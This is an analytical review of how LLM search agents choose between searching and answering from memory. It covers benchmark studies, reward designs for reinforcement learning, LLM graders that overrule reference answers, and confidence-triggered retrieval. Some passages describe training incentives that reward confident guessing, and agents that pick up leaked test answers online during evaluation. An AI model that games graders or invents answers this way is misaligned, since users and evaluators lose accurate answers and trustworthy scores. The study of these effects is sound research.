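Some loss of confidence after a failed search is reasonable. Suppose a remembered answer is right with probability $m$, and a search finds support for a right answer with probability $d$ and never for a wrong one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right is

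$$\frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d)+(1-m)}$$

With $m = 0.25$ and $d = 0.5$, the chance that the remembered answer is correct falls from 25% to 14% when the search finds no support. But it is still the agent's best answer unless the agent has found a better candidate, and this test doesn't penalize a wrong answer more than a blank. A user might well prefer an agent that admits it found no support.

The instructions may have encouraged the agents to give up their guesses. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a candidate that fitted most clues, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". Fan and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from refusals in the blocked test, so it isn't clear how many agents switched to a wrong answer and how many declined to answer.

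Rousseau and colleagues did make that separation in a similar experiment. When every search result was irrelevant, GPT-5 models set to low reasoning effort mostly abstained, while those set to high effort tended to use up their 100 tool calls searching. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent, mostly gave wrong answers instead, and its error rate rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. Answering from memory worked better on HotpotQA, whose multi-hop questions are easier. GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, answered 60% of them correctly even when every document contained false claims.

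The blocked test may also be unreliable because an agent with tools may start searching before it has worked through the clues, and so never reach the answer it would have given closed-book. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, avoided this problem by placing a tentative guess in the conversation before the agent searched. When the guess was correct, Qwen3.5-35B finished with the right answer on 46% of questions and Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model, on 34%. Without a guess, they did so on 29% and 13%. Both agents failed to return the right answer more than half the time, even when it was in the conversation and the library contained the supporting documents.

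In some of those failures, the agent never finished. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, Nemotron ended 118 of 203 runs without an answer the scoring software could read, usually after using all 20 of its search rounds.

### Where the queries come from

Fan and colleagues also traced the agents' queries on BrowseComp-Plus, with the evidence restored. They attributed a query to the model if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and to retrieval if it first appeared in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries came from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* estimates the share at 70% to 80% late in a search, based on the study's charts.

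This measure probably overstates how much agents ignore what they read. An agent might read that a band formed in Toronto, infer which castle the question means and search for it by name. The name first appeared in the model's reasoning, but a search result led to it. The share could also be rising because agents that run out of leads have little left to search from except their own ideas.

Searching from a guess is often sensible as well, particularly on BrowseComp, where answers are hard to find and easy to check. Suppose working forward from the clues takes $N$ searches, and one search is enough to confirm or rule out a guess that is right with probability $g$. Checking the guess first costs one search and saves $N$ searches with probability $g$, so it pays when

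$$gN > 1$$

Qwen3.5 averaged about 15 searches per question in Pagadala and colleagues' tests. At that rate, checking a guess is worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of being right.

The results also suggest that starting from a wrong guess reduces accuracy fairly little. A wrong guess, usually the model's own closed-book answer, lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 29% to 26%, while Nemotron's was higher with the guess than without it. But the guess made both agents more likely to give that same wrong answer. Qwen3.5 gave it on 10% of questions instead of 2%, and Nemotron on 21% instead of 3%.

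### Evidence that agents retrieve and do not use

More worryingly, the agents in the traced searches often seemed not to use evidence they had already found. Fan and colleagues counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, DeepSeek v3.2 used 32.2% of the supporting documents it found, Kimi-K2.5 31.5%, MiniMax M2.5 30.8% and GLM 5.1 24.7%. The true rates may be higher because the three-round limit misses evidence that an agent came back to later.

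A search agent can retrieve a document without reading the part that matters. Pagadala and colleagues tested this by placing a page that contained the answer at the top of the agent's first results, with a title and a 500-character preview. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Increasing the number of results per search from five to 20 helped agents retrieve more of the right documents, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

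Putting the decisive passage into the context worked much better. Compared with an on-topic passage that didn't settle the question, it raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less partly because it kept searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it searched until it hit the limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

Most models drop their own wrong answers once a passage containing the right one is in the context. In a separate test without search tools, Pagadala and colleagues inserted each model's earlier wrong answer as a confident statement, then supplied passages containing the right one. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-120B repeated the error in at most 3% of replies, but Nemotron did so in 27.5%. Fan and colleagues found low rates of evidence use in other models. If those models behave like the first three here, the low rates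 are more likely to come from not opening pages than from relying on memory over the evidence.

### Stopping at a plausible guess

Agents sometimes don't check their guesses at all. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes searches, code and files to specialised helper models. When the orchestrator was Qwen3-8B and wrote no reasoning before acting, it often stopped at a plausible answer from memory without verifying it.

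The orchestrator could also stop too soon after searching. In one example, it had to identify the two-word type of model that appeared in both a study by Manash Pratim Kashyap and work by the marketing scholar P. S. Fader on customer retention. It ran one general search, got an overview of the field and answered "discrete time", the first model type that seemed to fit. When it reasoned first, it recalled what Fader was known for, put both names in the query and found the right answer, "beta geometric".

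That success began with a hypothesis from memory, but starting that way caused a failure in another case. The orchestrator made a strong assumption about part of the question while reasoning, then searched for confirmation of it instead of the answer. Without written reasoning, it sent a neutral query and succeeded on the first try. In a third case, the orchestrator reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without trying to retrieve it.

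Reasoning helped on balance, raising the system's score on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, from 12.7% to 23.0%. Meanwhile, the average number of tool calls per question across all the study's benchmarks fell from 2.7 to 1.1. The individual cases, all from one small model, show how these failures happen but not how often.

### Questions too recent to remember

Fan and colleagues wrote a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, to measure how well agents search without help from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it. They drew events from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and discarded the famous ones. For one question, the agent has to name a short film about diaspora from a description of its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting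 method from the 1970s.

Other people then checked every question and removed it if they found older sources for the recent facts, if a second answer fitted all the clues, or if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes. To compare difficulty, a separate group tried both benchmarks with ordinary web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

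Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are not directly comparable to the best-of-four figures from the earlier tests.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
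| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Fan and colleagues describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, which fits nine of the 11 models. The models' order changed less than they suggest when they conclude that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance. The same three models led both lists, and the rank correlation between the lists was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most of the change came from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.92.

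The drops also don't line up with how much each model remembered. Fan and colleagues say the rankings changed because the models that had relied most on memory for their old scores fell furthest. But MiniMax M2.5 had nearly twice GLM 5.1's closed-book score and fell slightly less, so something besides memory must also contribute to the drops. For instance, agents may have more trouble finding pages about obscure recent events through the test's single search service, even if people with a full browser cope equally well.

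A more direct test would compare each model's success with search on the old questions it could answer closed-book and on those it couldn't. Agents can also still use memory while searching in LiveBrowseComp, because only one clue in each question has to be recent. What an agent knows about 1970s budgeting, for example, can still help it find the film company. The closed-book scores show that models didn't know the final answers, but LiveBrowseComp doesn't report query origins or evidence-use rates for the new questions. It does report that agents took more turns, and that the cluster of questions solved in very few turns on BrowseComp largely disappeared. This is what one would expect if agents could no longer quickly confirm their guesses, but the benchmark also discarded every question that a person solved within 30 minutes, which may have removed some of the quick ones.

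A second benchmark, *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Its 800 questions, which software agents wrote in English and Chinese, have answers that depend on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without. The score with tools is low partly because the researchers threw out any question that all six of their screening models answered correctly.

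### How fixed search tests wear out

Leading models now score so close together on BrowseComp that it does little to distinguish them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better searching must account for much of the rise in scores, but newer models may also have memorized more of the answers, and a single score combines the two effects.

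Agents can also find the answers to a test online while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that such leaks raised scores by up to four points on medical and science tests. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The effect seems smaller on BrowseComp, at least where the developer looks for it. Anthropic flagged three more leaked solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent run, and the run's score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%.

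Researchers can limit the problem by first measuring how much a model can answer from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on its 3,869 test questions. DeepSeek got 36.65% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%, so the paper used Qwen to write the final answers, since a correct answer from it was more likely to reflect what the search had found. Writing new questions is more thorough, but those questions also age. A model trained in late 2026 may already know facts that were 90 days old when Fan and colleagues wrote their questions, so researchers need to repeat the test without retrieval for every new model.

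Fresh questions, like those in LiveBrowseComp, still indicate what the agent should look for. *BlindToChange* (2026) found that agents often fail to search for relevant changes in the world when a request doesn't mention them. An agent could do well on LiveBrowseComp and still plan a meeting with an official who left office last month, because nothing in the request prompted it to check.

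## Training signals that reward answering from memory

Most stages of a language model's training reward it for producing the right words with no search tool available, so every stage could plausibly contribute to skipped searches. But the experiments that change a training signal and then count searches mostly concern the last stage, reinforcement learning, and searching often increases in them. For the earlier stages, the explanation is based mainly on reasoning about what each signal should encourage.

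### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model adjusts its weights to make each next token in an enormous body of text more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. When a biography continues "was born in" with "Hamburg", the loss is 3.0 for a model that gave "Hamburg" a probability of 5% and 0.7 for one that gave it 50%. The model can lower the loss by storing the fact or by picking it up from an earlier sentence, but it can't pause to look the fact up.

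Pretraining therefore rewards recall, but it also rewards using text in the context. A page that names Hamburg in its first line and again in its tenth teaches the model to copy from its context, a skill it later needs for search results. But the model gets no practice at retrieving text that isn't already in its context.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains none. A model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly double its error rate when judging whether given statements are valid. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to judge. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A search could correct many of these errors.

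Later training does not always teach a model to use retrieval. In May 2025, Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and none searched the web.

### Example answers

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses example conversations and again rewards the model for predicting the assistant's words. An example in which the assistant replies without searching makes the model more likely to begin a direct reply to similar questions, and so less likely to produce the marker that opens a search. How much this lowers search rates depends on how many of the examples contain a search.

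When the writer of a training example knows something the model doesn't, the example teaches the model to assert what its weights don't support. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on new information. According to Kalai and colleagues, false answers in that test first became rarer and later more common. That result isn't direct evidence about skipped searches.

Training examples that include searches can have a related problem. In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, in two ways. For the supervised version, GPT-4o answered about 13,000 questions, deciding for itself when to search, and the researchers trained on the roughly 8,000 examples it got right. They trained the other version with reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions, and it did better on all five test sets.

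One likely reason is that GPT-4o's search decisions suit a model that knows more than the small one. Without search, GPT-4o answered 36% of the test questions correctly, and the small model answered 22%. Whenever GPT-4o correctly recalled a fact that the small model lacked, the training example taught the small model to state that fact without searching. Wu and colleagues don't report how many examples were like this, and the two training methods differ in other ways, so this explanation of the gap is plausible but unconfirmed.

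### Preference ratings

Many developers then train on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. It cites earlier work for the claim and does not measure the effect itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, cite a similar bias in language models used as graders, which tend to favour answers that express no uncertainty.

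Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has also reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters who prefer confident answers would penalize "I'm not sure", but that preference gives them no reason to favor guessing over searching, since a searched answer can be just as confident and can cite a source. Ratings would discourage search only if raters did not check facts, or if they disliked the delay or the style of searched answers. The evidence that preference ratings cause models to search too little is therefore weak.

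### Right-or-wrong grading

The best-known argument about training incentives is that guessing is rewarded by the tests developers want their models to pass. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is never worse. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false claims.

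*Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The effect of this grading on model behaviour is an inference that assumes developers train and select models to score well under it.

The effect of the reward itself is easier to test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small models with no search tool. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount $r$ for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering gets an average reward of $2p-1$, so abstaining gives a higher reward when $p$ is below $(1+r)/2$. The table shows this break-even point and the results for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions.

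| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess was right 25% of the time. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining could never beat guessing, and the model never abstained. The test used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are meaningless, but the overall trend is clear. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, responded much more crudely and abstained on every question when the reward was 0.3.

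Reinforcement learning also cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces. On open-ended maths problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training. With eight attempts per problem, only about one problem in 400 would have produced any abstention to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model still never abstained. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of problems. A model that rarely searches has the same problem, because it seldom receives the reward that searching would earn.

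Other work suggests that training on correct answers alone makes models less willing to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models. It also describes experiments by Yin and colleagues, who trained models on school maths problems without tools and found that the models became more likely to invoke tools they did not have. This supports the idea that such training teaches a model to commit to something, but it is not evidence that the training favours memory, because the models committed to tool calls.

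### Guessing, abstaining and searching

Kalai and his co-authors compare guessing with abstaining, but a model with a search tool can also search. Under right-or-wrong grading, with the symbols used earlier, abstaining is worth 0, guessing from memory is worth $p_m$, and searching first is worth $p_s - c$. If the grader subtracts nothing for the search, this grading favors searching over guessing whenever searching raises accuracy at all.

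The argument does apply once a search has failed. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search turns up no confident answer, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no answer to find. The grading incentive explains why a model might invent an answer after an unsuccessful search, but not why it would skip the search.

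The grading could still encourage skipped searches indirectly. Developers often run tests such as MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, without a search tool, so models can only score higher through better recall and reasoning. A model that gains nothing by admitting ignorance also gets little practice in acting on its own doubt, which it needs to do to decide well when to search. Both effects are plausible, but they are inferred from the incentives.

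A penalty for wrong answers makes searching more attractive. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, answering from memory has an expected score of $(1+k)\,p_m - k$, and searching first has an expected score of $(1+k)\,p_s - k - c$. The gain in accuracy needed to justify a search therefore falls from $c$ to $c/(1+k)$, as in the earlier rule for harmful errors.

Kalai and his co-authors propose a penalty of this kind. Each test question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident, and the model would lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Since $1+k$ then equals $1/(1-t)$, the gain needed to justify a search is $c(1-t)$. For $c = 0.05$, the required gain falls from 5 percentage points with no penalty to 2.5 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $t = 0.9$. Some exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties.

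The derivation assumes that the model always answers. If it can abstain, a large penalty for wrong answers may discourage searching instead of encouraging it. Suppose $t = 0.9$, so that a wrong answer loses 9 points, with $p_m = 0.55$, $p_s = 0.85$ and $c = 0.05$. A model that must answer scores −3.5 on average from memory and −0.55 after searching, so it should search. A model that can say "I don't know" scores 0 by doing so immediately, which is better than either. If every search leaves it 85% confident, it will learn to abstain without searching.

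Searching becomes worthwhile again if the results show the model which questions it can answer reliably. Suppose 80% of searches find a good page, after which the model is right 98% of the time, and the other 20% find little and leave it right 33% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 85%. But if the model answers only after finding a good page, it earns 0.8 points on each of those questions, which averages 0.64 across all questions, or 0.59 after the deduction for searching. Under a heavy penalty for wrong answers, a search must therefore make some answers reliable enough to give, and raising average accuracy is not sufficient.

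It is also unclear how well models adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to teach models to behave differently at different confidence targets, and proposes a new training method to do so. The new method also trains models only to choose between answering and abstaining, without the option to search.

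### What reinforcement learning rewards

The effect of training on searching is easiest to observe in reinforcement learning, because the model can use the search tool during training. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Suppose a model attempts one question eight times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All four attempts that search are right, and one of the four that answer from memory is right, so the average score is 0.625. The attempts that search average 1 and the attempts from memory average 0.25, so training makes the model more likely to search.

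If all eight attempts are right, every score equals the average, and training favours neither searching nor answering from memory. The push toward searching therefore depends on how often answers from memory are wrong on the training questions.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version of this reward. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for searching. The researchers told the model it could search any number of times if it lacked some knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and gave them a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search.

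Searches per question rose during training. Across seven test sets, the best 7-billion-parameter version answered 43.1% of questions exactly right, compared with 30.4% when always retrieving once and 27.6% after the same kind of training without a search engine. This is direct evidence against the idea that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to rely on memory. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar rise in tool calls on maths problems.

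The result may not carry over fully to larger models. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 13% and 18% of the questions in its two training sets, so answering from memory usually failed. The same reward would give a much weaker incentive to search to a model that already remembers most of the training answers.

Some training also deducts something for searching. For MMSearch-R1, Wu and colleagues used

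$$\text{reward} = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} \times \text{search penalty} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

Accuracy is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the format score is 1 if the model follows the required layout. The search penalty lowers the accuracy term only when a correct answer used search, so searching doesn't lower the reward for a wrong answer.

The paper gives the penalty factor as 0.1. A 10% deduction for correct answers after a search fits the training curves much better than the literal reading, under which those answers would earn a tenth of the credit of answers from memory. Removing the penalty raised the reward only slightly, even though the model then searched on almost every question.

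With that deduction, and ignoring the format score, the expected reward is $0.9p_s$ for searching first and $p_m$ for answering from memory, where $p_s$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities of answering correctly each way. If $p_s$ is 0.80, answering from memory gets the higher reward once $p_m$ passes 0.72. At a $p_m$ of 0.75, a model would get 75 of 100 such questions right from memory and 80 by searching, but its total reward would be 75 from memory and 72 by searching. So when $p_m$ is between 0.72 and 0.80, the training signal rewards answering from memory even though searching would be more accurate.

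Other designers have chosen the reverse. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 to the reward when the model has searched and its answer is at least partly right. If every answer is either fully right or fully wrong, searching is then worth $1.1p_s$, and the choices compare as follows:

| Reward | Effect of searching on a correct answer's reward | Memory earns more when $p_m$ passes, if $p_s$ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
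| Search-R1 | None | 0.80 |
| MMSearch-R1 | Minus 10% | 0.72 |
| SIGHT | Plus 0.1 | 0.88 |

MMSearch-R1's deduction should do little harm on questions the model cannot answer from memory. If $p_m$ is zero, any chance of success makes searching worthwhile, because the deduction never exceeds a tenth of the reward. The test results support this. The trained model used 88.5% of its permitted searches on a set built from recent news, where the original model had answered 12.8% of questions from memory. It used 42.5% on SimpleVQA, a set of short factual questions where the original model had answered 38.4% from memory. Over all five test sets, the trained model was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a model of the same size that always searched, and it made about a third fewer searches.

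This restraint also depended on the balanced question set. When Wu and colleagues kept the penalty but trained on their original, unbalanced set, the search rate again approached 100%. The balanced set contained about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that did not. Wu and colleagues counted a question as not needing a search if an earlier version of the model answered it correctly without searching in any of eight attempts. A model with only a 20% chance of answering a question correctly from memory has an 83% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts, so some of the 1,600 probably did need a search.

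Wu and colleagues also found that, after training, the model answered more questions correctly without searching. They conclude that it had become better at using its internal knowledge. It may instead have stopped searching on questions it could already answer.

### The correctness-only plateau

An outcome reward can raise the number of searches without teaching a model to use what it finds. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a correct final answer looks the same whether the model drew it from retrieved evidence or recalled it after a redundant search, so both earn full reward. This could contribute to the low rates of evidence use in search agents, although *Search-G1* does not test that link.

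Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training that seems to have favoured answering from memory. He trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent, rewarding it only for the correctness of its final answer. Accuracy rose until around step 2,000, then levelled off below the published results of Search-R1, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Verma's explanation is that the reward depended on whether the answer was right but gave no guidance on how to reach it, so training strengthened the model's existing habits, including answering from memory when it should have searched.

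He gives no search counts for this run, so the habit is his diagnosis and not a measurement. Other things also held the agent back:

- The reward was nearly all-or-nothing, so the attempts at a question often scored the same and gave training no signal. Partial credit for partly correct answers and other fixes lifted the plateau somewhat, but Verma reports that the agent still answered from memory too often.
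- A limit on turns cut the agent off before it could finish multi-hop questions. Raising the limit to four improved accuracy on them by about 15 points.
- The description of the search tool was poor. A better one raised validation accuracy strongly in a run that also continued training. Changing only the wording, with no further training, added about one point on average.

In a later run from the same project, Verma removed every part of the reward except the score for correctness. The agent then made far more searches than it needed, without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. He stopped the run at about step 600. A similar reward thus preceded too little searching in one account and too much in another. A reward that doesn't depend on how the agent reached a correct answer can let either habit develop, and these runs, on one small agent, don't show what determines which one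 does.

Verma then added a reward for answers that matched the retrieved text and penalties for each tool call, repeated queries and malformed calls, all of which applied whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000, the agent was making about one query per question and its training reward was still rising, but its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Several terms changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the tool-call penalty alone. But a penalty that also applies to wrong answers discourages searching on hard questions, which the model is likely to get wrong anyway. MMSearch-R1 avoids this by penalizing searches only when the answer is correct.

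### Graders that trust their own memory

Scoring answers by exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. The alternative is to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the answer being scored, and have it judge whether the two answers match. The judge's own parametric knowledge can conflict with the reference.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. They replaced each reference answer with a different name or term, then checked whether the judge accepted answers that matched the new reference and rejected answers that matched the old one. In one example, a judge marked "Lando Norris" as incorrect although that was the reference answer it had been given.

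Replacing the reference answer with a random one of the same type lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers should have passed, so a judge that failed every answer would have scored 50%. The largest drops came from judges rejecting answers that matched the reference they were supposed to use. When the replacement was wrong but plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set.

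The judge's prior beliefs caused most of these errors. When the new reference agreed with the judge's own wrong answer, the drop almost vanished. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

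If a judge like this scored attempts during training, it could reward outdated memory. Suppose a fact has changed, the model and the judge both remember the old version, and a search finds the new one 80% of the time. If the judge grades by its own belief instead of the reference with probability $e$, an answer from search scores about $0.8(1-e)$ on average and the remembered answer scores $e$. Searching scores higher unless $e$ exceeds $0.8/1.8$, or about 44%.

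A strong judge is unlikely to err that often, particularly since judges overruled the reference least on fast-changing facts. A weaker judge could still reduce the advantage of searching so much that a penalty cancels it. These are inferences, because Lee and colleagues tested judges only as evaluators. Search-R1 and MMSearch-R1 used exact matching in training, though GPT-4o graded MMSearch-R1's test answers.

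An outdated reference answer would do more harm than a grader that doesn't always follow the reference. If an agent trains on old questions with live web search, it can find the current answer and lose the reward because that answer doesn't match the old reference, while an attempt that relied on memory earns full marks. This is the case $e = 1$, and it can arise even when the grader follows the reference perfectly. Jin and his co-authors avoided the problem by pairing older questions with an old copy of Wikipedia.

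## Retrieval triggered by low confidence

Software around a model can change when it searches without retraining it. The software estimates how sure the model is of an answer and runs a search when the model is unsure, a method known as adaptive retrieval. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how likely the model is to answer the question correctly from memory.
2. Compare the estimate with a threshold.
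3. If the estimate is below the threshold, retrieve text and add it to the context.
4. Answer, using any retrieved text.

The estimate replaces $p_m$ in the search rule, so if searching worked equally well on every question, the right threshold would be $p_s - c$. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) justify a threshold in a similar way, provided that searching helps less as confidence rises.

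### Where the estimate comes from

The signals that researchers have tried since 2022 differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

A system can also use the popularity of a question's subject to decide when to search, without measuring the model's confidence. Mallen and colleagues proposed searching when the subject is obscure, because models answer such questions less reliably, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still lists popularity as a simple trigger. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) notes that skipping the search for popular subjects can also make answers more accurate.

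Stated confidence requires only the ability to prompt the model, because the software asks for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A related method, from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they know the answer.

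Token probabilities are available from open models but not from every commercial service. FLARE (2023) checks them as the model writes. When a token's probability falls below a set threshold, FLARE retrieves text, rewrites the uncertain part and continues. DRAGIN (2024) ignores common words, whose probabilities reveal little about missing facts, and uses the model's attention weights to choose the query words.

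Software can estimate a model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. If eight answers name the same film director, the software accepts the name, and if they name four different directors, it searches. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording. Rowen (2024) compares answers in English and Chinese, or from two different models.

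SeaKR (2024) calculates a model's uncertainty from its internal activations, searches when that uncertainty is too high, and keeps the retrieved snippet that lowers it most. Because the method needs these activations, only someone who can run the model can use it.

Two other designs need training. Self-RAG fine-tunes the model to write special tokens that trigger retrieval and rate the retrieved passages. Adaptive-RAG trains a separate classifier to sort questions by complexity into those that need no retrieval, one round or several, so the model may still answer a simple question about an obscure person without retrieval.

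Tang and colleagues warn that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly, and that a router acts on an unchecked estimate of what the model knows.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions closed-book. It gets 48 right of the 60 it is confident about, and 12 right of the 40 it is unsure about. A search would give the right answer 85% of the time in both groups. Each correct answer adds 1 point to the score, and each search subtracts 0.05.

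| Policy | Searches | Right answers | Right answers minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Search 40 questions chosen at random | 40 | 70 | 68 |
| Search the 40 unsure questions | 40 | 82 | 80 |
| Always search | 100 | 85 | 80 |

The trigger adds 22 right answers with its 40 searches. Searching 40 random questions would add 10, so the confidence signal accounts for the other 12.

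Searching the other 60 questions would add only three right answers, one for every 20 searches, which is just enough to break even. If a wrong answer does as much harm as four right answers do good, those three corrections are worth 15 right answers, and always searching is clearly better.

The trigger leaves 18 answers wrong. Six are failed searches, and the other 12 are confident errors that it never checked.

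### Comparisons since 2025

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight published systems with 27 general measures of uncertainty. They tested all of them with Llama 3.1 8B and a keyword search over Wikipedia, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. The table shows results for three of the datasets, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. The last row gives results for a measure that uses the uncertainty of the most uncertain token in an answer written without retrieval.

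| Method | Model calls per question | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 1 | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 28.6% (0) |
| Always search once | 1 | 49.6% (1.00) | 61.0% (1.00) | 41.0% (1.00) |
| FLARE | 2.1 to 5.1 | 45.0% (2.07) | 64.8% (1.39) | 37.2% (4.07) |
| DRAGIN | 4.1 to 5.1 | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 43.0% (2.56) |
| Rowen (both checks) | 53.4 to 59.8 | 49.4% (7.27) | 65.6% (6.93) | 35.4% (7.63) |
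| Adaptive-RAG | 1.5 to 4.6 | 49.6% (0.98) | 62.8% (0.54) | 41.4% (2.34) |
| Highest token entropy | 1.2 to 2.0 | 50.6% (0.73) | 65.0% (0.22) | 41.4% (0.99) |

With 500 questions per set, a gap of one or two points means little. The methods differ much more in how many searches and model calls they make. On TriviaQA, the simple entropy trigger searched on about a fifth of the questions and came within two points of DRAGIN, which averaged two searches per question. SeaKR made 14.6 model calls per question on Natural Questions and scored 40.6%, below the model's closed-book result.

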